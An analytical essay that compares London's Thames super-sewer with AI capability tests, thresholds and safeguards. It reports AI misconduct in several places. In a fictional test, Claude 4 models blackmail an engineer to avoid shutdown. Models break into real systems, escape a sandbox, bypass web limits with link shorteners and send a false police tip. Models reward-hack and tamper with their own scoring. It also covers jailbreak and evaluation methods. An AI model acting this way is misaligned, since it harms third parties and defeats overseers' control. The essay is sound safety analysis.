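The lead time was about eighteen years from the government's decision to the last connection, or twenty-four from the start of the study. Construction and connection took only about nine of those twenty-four years, so faster digging could not have brought the total below fifteen.

During those twenty-four years London's population grew by about a quarter, or 1% a year. The slow repair harmed the river, but when the engineers finished, the problem was still recognisably the one they had studied in 2001. If the load had doubled every year, it would have outgrown the tunnel long before they finished designing it.

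The tunnel's estimated cost was £4.7 billion at the end of August 2026, according to Bazalgette Finance's *Publication of a Prospectus and Project Update* (2026), a notice from the company that issues the project's bonds. Thames Water's customers pay for the tunnel through their bills.

### An 86% fall in a dry year

The volume of storm overflows fell by 86% in 2025, according to Thames Water's first annual report on the tunnel, released in October 2026. The short summary in Good News For The UK's *Sewage discharges into the River Thames fall by 86 per cent* (2026) gives no baseline for the fall. This omission is important because, by the Rivers Trust's calculation, the Thames Water region was nearly 35% drier in 2025 than in 2024.

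Overflows across England, most of which have no new tunnel, spilled for 48% fewer hours in 2025 than in 2024, which gives a rough idea of how much the weather helped. If Thames Water's baseline was also 2024, and dry weather alone would have cut London's volume by the same 48%, then 52 of every 100 cubic metres spilled in 2024 would have remained. The tunnel would have reduced those 52 to 14, a cut of about 73%. This estimate is rough, because hours and volumes don't fall at the same rate and the tunnel was already catching some sewage in late 2024, but it suggests that the tunnel prevented most of the spillage that dry weather would have left.

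London's super sewer probably captured about 13 million tonnes of sewage in the first year after its last connection, or about a third of what used to spill in a typical year. Tideway's *London super sewer captures four-and-a-half Wembley Stadiums' worth of sewage* (2026) gives a figure of more than 18 million tonnes, but this is a running total, and Costain had already reported 5½ million when that connection was made. Dry weather explains some of the gap between the year's catch and the typical spill. Earlier works had also reduced the spills, though it is hard to tell by how much. A forecast made before one of those works, the Lee Tunnel, opened said it would capture 16 million tonnes a year, while Thames Water now puts the figure at 5 million.

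By June 2025, Tideway was reporting that the connected outlets had not discharged since February. Its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) puts the number of spills avoided at more than 1,000. Spill counts are now harder to compare between years because Thames Water merged several old overflows into three new ones in its 2025 returns. The same water that counts as ten spills from ten separate outlets counts as only one from a shared outlet.

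### Too little rain for the test

The dry weather that made the tunnel's results look better also delayed its final tests. Engineers have to watch how the tunnel behaves as it fills during a storm, and after February 2025 too little water reached it for some of the required checks. Bazalgette Finance now expects final acceptance between February and August 2028, rather than by 31 August 2027 as planned. Ofwat does not intend to fine Tideway for the delay, and the two are discussing a new timetable and more funding.

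By mid-August 2026, the tunnel had diverted more than 21 million cubic metres of sewage. One of its busiest days came in late 2024, when only 12 of the 21 connections were live. Tideway's *Super sewer progress* reports that the two tunnels captured nearly 850,000 tonnes in 24 hours, a little over half of what they can hold. That was useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the complete system can handle a storm large enough to fill it.

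The engineers can calculate how the tunnel should behave in such a storm, but they must wait for a real one to test it. They may have to run the tunnel for more than three years after the last connection before they can complete the acceptance tests. Until then, London is relying partly on the designers' calculations.

### Doubts about the river

The tunnel reduces the sewage in the Thames by sending more of it through treatment, but the river may still not be safe to swim in. Treatment removes most of the pollution but doesn't necessarily kill the bacteria. In FulhamSW6's *Concerns Raised About Water Quality Ahead of Boat Race*, Thames Water explains that it isn't funded to disinfect treated water routinely, because the stretch of river used for the race is not an official bathing area.

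The campaign group River Action tested the water near Hammersmith Bridge in early 2024, before the tunnel opened. Its *Findings of high Thames E.coli levels discovered* (2024) gives an average of 2,863 colonies of the gut bacterium *E. coli* per 100 ml and a peak of 9,801. The group used 1,000 as the limit for safe bathing. A year later, Thames Water cited measurements from the same stretch, taken by Fulham Reach Boat Club, that would rate as excellent. The change is encouraging, but the later measurements came during a dry spell, when even the old sewers would have spilled less. The Boat Race organisers still called water quality a concern and kept their precautions for the rowers.

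In City AM's *Thames Tideway Tunnel* collection, Robin Mortimer of the Port of London Authority welcomed the tunnel but argued that it would not clean up the Thames on its own. It can't stop sewage from entering the river upstream of London, and it doesn't enlarge the street drains and local sewers that failed in 2021. In March 2024, the London Assembly's *Creating a sustainable water system for London* urged Thames Water to invest faster in the parts of the city that the tunnel doesn't cover, so that their sewers could cope with intense rain.

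## Have AI capability tests and thresholds been outrun?

Developers once argued that their models were not dangerous because the models failed certain capability tests. Newer models pass many of those tests, so the tests can no longer support that argument. It is harder to judge whether thresholds have been outrun, because developers and lawmakers expected models to cross them. A crossing therefore matters most when the protection it requires isn't ready.

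### How a test rules out a danger

A rule-out test uses a task that is easier than the dangerous one, because a model that can't do the easier task presumably can't do the dangerous one either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, includes one. One of the policy's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company, or to speed up AI development dramatically. Testing for that directly would be slow and difficult, so Anthropic decided to test instead whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. As long as models couldn't, the company would treat the larger danger as ruled out.

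Failing the easier task suggests that a model can't do the dangerous one, but a model that passes may be far from the dangerous task or already capable of it, and the test doesn't show which. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it.

Even repeated failures are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. A model that succeeds at a hacking task 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so a tester who sees ten failures can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. An attacker with that success rate and ten attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once, by the same formula that gives the chance of at least one flood in ten years. To rule out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence, the tester would need nearly 300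 failures in a row.

Testers also have to get the model to do its best work. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

Testing a model on easier tasks to rule out success on harder ones works only if the easier tasks are also easier for the model, and people may misjudge that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports success rates on hacking challenges that use real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the "Easy" challenges, 15% of the "Medium" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium.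 That could be chance, but if the labels don't match what is difficult for models, failure on a lower tier is poor evidence that a model would fail on a higher one.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This written argument, which readers have to judge for themselves, replaced a test with a pass mark.

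### Margins written as multiples of computation

The first safety frameworks included a numerical margin. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2, and level 3 would require much stronger security and protection against misuse. A model would count as level 3 if it already had the dangerous abilities, or if further work could bring them out for less than 1% of the original training cost. The threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own was a 50% success rate across a list of tasks.

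Anthropic committed to re-testing its models during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from better tools and further training. The tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

The interval between tests has to be smaller than the margin between warning and danger. Suppose the warning test starts to detect trouble at an effective compute of 1, the danger begins at 6, and the developer tests at every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model passes a test just under 1 and the developer doesn't test again until just under 4. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of only about 1.5 before the danger begins, and the developer has to finish the new safeguards or stop training before then. If the developer tested only at every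 sixfold increase, the warning could come at the same moment as the danger.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, set tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The company promised an adequate safety buffer but gave no figure for it. A sixfold buffer would have been too small. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had the shortest interval of the three frameworks, with tests for every doubling of effective compute.

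Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted less than a year. The October 2024 review found that the company had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, because no available technique could predict capability that confidently. This is like specifying a safety factor of six for a beam whose strength no one can calculate. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk while models improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need real predictions later.

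The same review found that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month limit. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests tend to underestimate a model. This is reasonable, because a rushed test can wrongly rule out a capability. But the change doubled the time in which improvements could accumulate unmeasured, and Anthropic admitted in its 2024 policy that it had no way to convert those improvements into effective compute. The policy kept the fourfold increase as one of two triggers for a full assessment and measured the other in calendar months.

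In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy from scratch. Version 3.0 is built around a roadmap of safety goals and periodic Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the safety levels that organised the 2023 policy in an appendix of notes. The think tank GovAI welcomed the reports for increasing transparency but pointed out that they still rely largely on the company's own word. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also gives the best defence of the change, which is that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow. GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

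Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure in 2025 and now says it will test its most powerful models regularly. OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Thresholds remain common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found them in 9 of the 12 published policies, and the same number included some commitment on when to evaluate. Some developers also fix the baseline against which they measure danger. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, so the spread of capable AI can't make a dangerous model look ordinary. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies'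 language models from the baseline for the same reason, but allowed a model to move down a level if the world's defences improved.

### Used-up tests and their replacements

Developers' recent results include several tests on which models score too near the maximum to show further improvement. In one, Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company cautioned that the test appears saturated and measures performance in simulation, so the high score is weak evidence of real danger.

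GPT-6 Astra has also reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The security company Penligent lists its score as 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's newer version, covering June to August 2026, Astra scored 39% and Sol about 11%. This version leaves room to measure improvement again, and models are less likely to have seen its answers in training, but it too will need replacing as models improve.

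Neither model solved any challenges in Irregular's hardest tier, "Elite", so that tier can still help rule out a capability, though the doubts about tier labels and the number of attempts still apply. On a set of 22 smaller challenges from the same company, Astra solved 20 at least once.

Replacing a test doesn't restore the argument that used the old one to rule out a dangerous capability. A harder test can support a new argument only if it is still easier than the dangerous task. As models improve, they fail fewer of these easier tests, and eventually the only task they still fail is the dangerous one itself.

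### A small network and a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked this process more closely than most. Its earlier tests were short hacking puzzles. No model could solve the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. AISI now builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets in attacking them without human help.

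One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Results were still improving at that limit, so a lower limit alone might have produced a lower score.

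A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first. By May a newer version of the same model had beaten Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the original failure had been used to rule out this capability, that conclusion would have held for about a month.

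AISI had already concluded in April that tests on undefended networks would soon no longer show differences between the best models. It spent five months developing a harder test network, or range, called Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separate domains of Windows computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak path for the attacker to find.

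A model began with a machine on the network and no password for the Windows domains. It was told only to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research domain, which would give it control there. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of the operating system. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

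| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run used 73 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed for each attempt on the much easier network in April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

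The test had important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. No people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. The testers turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most companies rely on.

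The test range also had a router error that let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach the protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had to defeat the internal defences, but they could skip a stage that AISI had meant to include. The 23 successes are therefore strong evidence that the two models can break hardened services on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could rob a well-run bank.

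Easy test conditions are useful for ruling out a capability. If the models had failed with no defenders, a helpful router and no safeguards, AISI could have argued with some confidence that they would also fail against a guarded network. Because they succeeded, AISI needs a harder range to find the limit of their ability. The test's limits shouldn't fully reassure defenders, because AISI thinks that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

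Building a cyber range now takes about as long as the ability it measures takes to double. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability. Zero Energy took five months to build, far less time than London's tunnel, but OpenAI's best models got through it every time.

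### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

Over the same months, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability went from a distant possibility to a rating the company gave its own models. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when told only the goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. It later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the threshold, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

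AISI judged that its results support the rating for both models. Zero Energy closely resembles the second route because the models received only a goal, faced a hardened network, and had to invent techniques. It is debatable how hardened the network was, given the router error and the missing defenders. On the first route, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra found exploitable new flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. Irregular's unsolved Elite challenges suggest that Astra can't yet do this for every well-protected target. Since either route is enough, the rating looks sound.

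The Critical rating is also the highest in OpenAI's framework, so the next large gain in hacking ability won't cross any threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. If a signatory's model reaches the top tier, the company must add another.

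### Fixed figures in law

Legislators have mostly used a cruder measure, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53, passed that year, uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The law also requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk.

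When the EU set its threshold at 10²⁵, only a few models were near it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it, and the number has almost certainly grown since. The American threshold is ten times higher and took longer to reach, but Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, is well above it.

Over time, a fixed threshold for training operations catches more models that are ordinary by current standards. It also misses more models that would have alarmed the people who set it, because it ignores better algorithms. Developers chose effective compute for their own frameworks because it accounts for these improvements. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations could do what once took 10²⁵, and it would fall well below the European threshold.

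The EU's lawmakers expected this. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, although Parliament and the member states can object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't one. California's process is slower because the legislature has to pass any changes to the definitions, which a state department must recommend every year from 2027. Bazalgette's allowance of a quarter of an inch of rain had no procedure for revising it.

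### A threshold is meant to be crossed

Developers can reply that none of these crossings is a failure. The 2024 Anthropic policy defines a capability threshold as "a trigger" for moving to a higher standard of protection. On this view, a threshold is like the mark on a river gauge at which operators close a flood barrier, and reaching it is a failure only if the barrier is still under construction.

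The reply is largely right, and it corrects a misreading of the London comparison. A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. The counterpart of the sewers' design capacity, a quarter of an inch of rain a day, is the level of ability that existing safeguards can handle. A model exceeds that capacity when it passes this level before the next safeguards are ready. The reply applies best to the 10²⁵ line, whose whole purpose is to bring duties into force.

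But a trigger is useful only if someone notices in time that a model has crossed it, and the loss of rule-out tests makes that harder. Companies can partly compensate by acting before they have proof. When OpenAI could no longer exclude the Critical level, it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls to suit a model at that level. The drawback is false alarms, which become more frequent as tests saturate and may tempt a company to raise the threshold.

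The required protection also has to stay fixed as models become more capable. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause or delay its work whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Critics of the 2026 rewrite objected that the original promise had not depended on what competitors did. An update that April clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, which is a much weaker assurance. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the changes after the first were small, and a policy that never changed would soon be obsolete. Still, outsiders can hardly check whether safeguards were ready on time if the company can revise the requirements as its models improve.

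OpenAI's response to Astra is the best available test of the reply, and the result is mixed. Its framework requires safeguards against a Critical model during development. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* reports that when the early results came in, the company suspended internal work that lacked the newly required security controls. The trigger therefore worked well before release, but some of the protection was not yet in place when OpenAI found that it might need it.

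## Have AI safeguards and security practices been outrun?

In London, the load outgrew sewers that were working as Bazalgette had specified. Only some safety failures are exceedances like this one. Other measures are defective, meaning they never met their specification, like the car park floors that were weaker than intended because the shear rules were inadequate. In a third kind of case, the load and the measure stay the same but people start to require more of the measure, as happened with London's overflows under the European directive on waste water.

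A measure was defective if it would have failed even under the load its designers had in mind. If it would have held under that load, and its designers wouldn't have called the actual outcome a failure, the standard has risen. The remaining cases are exceedances.

The record for AI is mixed. Anthropic's checks on its training environments did not keep up with growth, nor did the safety training it had designed for chatbots, and OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment. But several of the best-known incidents of 2026 came from plain defects rather than growth, and misuse filters have become stronger.

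### Misuse filters are harder to defeat

Many misuse filters are classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Attackers try to get past them with jailbreaks, which disguise a forbidden request or manipulate the model into answering it. A universal jailbreak works on almost any forbidden question in a field. Universal jailbreaks matter most for biological weapons, because someone trying to make such a weapon would need answers to a long series of questions.

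One measure of a filter's capacity is how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding one. The prototype also refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the company built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it in an eight-level challenge. After roughly 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

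A year later, Anthropic published results for a new generation of filters. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got the guarded model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. The new filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so they hadn't become stronger just by refusing more.

Developers' tests of their own filters call for some caution, but AISI found the same trend. In December 2025 it reported that its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so skilled attackers could still get through with enough time.

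None of this shows that safeguards or security practices have been outrun. Needing seven hours of a specialist's time is a minor obstacle for a government but a serious one for the novices OpenAI's biological weapons threshold covers.

Hours measure only human effort, though. In February 2026, AISI researchers described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and defeated a filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack set off the filters many times before it succeeded, so a company could have stopped it by watching for repeated alarms, but not by using a filter that judges each conversation separately.

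A filter could also become inadequate as models grow more capable, even if it remains as hard to defeat as ever. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand. The miss hardly matters if the model can do little more than repeat a textbook, but it matters far more if the model can take over a hardened network, as OpenAI's latest models did in AISI's tests. Anthropic appears to share this worry, since it is withholding new frontier models from general release until its filters improve.

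### Repair periods set for human attackers

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and keep quiet until a fix is ready. Google's security researchers popularised a 90-day limit on this secrecy. Once the fix is out, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, so everyone who runs the software has to update it before that happens. Organisations commonly allow days or weeks for updates.

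Both periods depend on how fast attackers work. Suppose someone else would find a given flaw once in five years on average. The chance of this happening within 90 days is about 5%, but it would rise to about 39% if AI tools made the search ten times faster. The rates are only illustrative, but a fairly safe period can become risky in this way without anybody changing it. A 90-day limit comes with no estimate like the ones cryptographers publish of the work needed to break a key. Those estimates told them 1024-bit RSA was ageing long before AI agents helped find new weaknesses in it.

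In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested these periods. The flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that they had existed for more than a decade. Researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of maintainers had known of the problem since then.

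In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, working partly with AI, developed working attacks and told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development. Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, instead credits another company, Wiz, with finding the problem through AI-assisted fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks). Either way, AI helped find a serious weakness in software that people had studied for decades.

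Fixes for four versions of PHP came out on 21 October. The flaws had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, and security agencies told operators to install the fixes at once or take their systems offline, as Kelly reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Thirty-two British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed.

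### Attempts without a mass attack

Reports conflict on how early the attacks began. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the release. The software company Chainguard cited such reports to justify shipping fixes to its customers before the agreed date. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the reports didn't hold up and that releasing early was a mistake.

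Attempted attacks also don't show that real organisations were breached. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted successful attacks on honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract intruders, but had seen no evidence of a breach at a real organisation. Kelly had reported that a working exploit was online before the fixes, but Sanabria judged that none of the public exploits worked and that only the companies Calif and Trail of Bits had working versions, which they kept private. According to Ferreira's headline, the exploit was ravaging servers, but Whittaker wrote at the end of October that the wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted.

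It is hard to tell whether the quick response prevented a disaster or whether none was coming. Sanabria credited luck for much of the outcome, because the flaws were very hard to exploit, and thought somebody else would eventually manage it. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs in old routers and storage devices, which he considered low-risk unless they were exposed to an untrusted network. Researchers soon reported another flaw, but *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that it would not get an emergency fix.

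The flaws had been defects since the code was written. The early reports and Chainguard's early release came from people failing to coordinate, not from AI outrunning the secrecy period, and the repair period was apparently long enough. The 2024 decision to leave the bugs alone looks more like London's sewers. The maintainers in effect allowed for a certain level of attacker skill, and two years later researchers with AI tools exceeded it. That counts as an exceedance if attackers could not have exploited the bugs in 2024, but if a patient expert could have done so then, the decision was a mistake when it was made.

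### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, then a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. It widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found no other incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

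These incidents were plain defects. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected, so the models had no barrier to overcome. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the Mythos 5 in the July disclosure. Greater capability didn't cause the defects, but it made them more dangerous, as heavier cars do to a badly designed floor. A model too weak to break into anything would have done little harm with the same connection.

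In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The models' training didn't make up for this. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked them. The models never strayed from the exercise or hid what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop.

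AISI's own incident belongs in a different category. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The environment worked as intended, and AISI would have counted harm to outsiders as a failure under any standard. If earlier models had behaved acceptably in the same conditions, this was an exceedance. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default, which raises the standard for later tests.

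A stronger example comes from OpenAI, whose models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox (an isolated computing environment) during an evaluation. Software failures are harder to sort into defects and exceedances than sewer failures, because an overloaded sewer has nothing wrong with it, while attackers nearly always get into software through some flaw. If every such flaw counted as a defect, software could hardly suffer an exceedance at all. It seems more useful to ask what a competent builder could have promised. A builder can promise to disconnect a test from the internet, but not that a sandbox has no undiscovered flaws. The most anyone can promise is that finding a flaw takes more skill than the model inside has, and a more capable model can make that promise false.

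### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a further set of cases, all with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
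- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies, and the company briefed the White House. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

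These cases give the sewer comparison little support. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so the false tip didn't require the abilities of the newest systems. And if a link shortener can defeat a limit on web access, the limit was badly designed. Anthropic considered the cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This raised the standard by forbidding even access that had caused no trouble, though it will make some tests less realistic.

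### Reviews that fell behind

Anthropic's checks on its own training are a closer match for London's sewers. Much of a model's later training uses environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The company therefore reviewed its environments before and during training. The review process grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated check of every environment, with people deciding the flagged cases.

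By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, so flawed tasks got through even though nothing had broken. Load and capacity are unusually easy to compare here because both are numbers of environments in a given period. The load was the number of new environments Anthropic produced, not the ability of its models.

In April Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from loopholes to broken tasks, and returned them to use only once they were fixed. Anthropic stopped the growth during the repair, but London couldn't ask its residents to stop using water for the twenty-four years its tunnel took.

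Defects also contributed to the trouble. Misconfigurations caused some runs to train accidentally on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct alarms as false, which a faster review system wouldn't fix.

To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments with known or suspected loopholes. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The company's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the summer's incidents, but doesn't consider them the only cause.

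The company had also worried about its wider security, concluding in early April that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses" because Mythos was worth stealing and employees were using far more autonomous agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their goals by early summer. The company had noticed its safety margin shrinking before it ran out. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran, and the incidents disclosed that summer had happened in evaluations.

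### Safety training designed for chat

Alignment training is further training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. A developer cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so the training has to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's training failed to do this. In a test with a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models acting on their own discovered that their operators planned to shut them down, and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent it.

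The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough while people mainly chatted with Claude, but not for a model that could read email and act by itself. The training still did what its designers had built it to do, so this counts as an exceedance. Unlike London's, which came from Londoners sending more of the same water down the pipes, this one came from Anthropic giving its models a new kind of work.

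Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehaviour by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test situations and showed the assistant behaving well. Across three fictional tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained why the model should behave well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

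The researchers then tried new examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The reasoning in the advice appears to have mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why.

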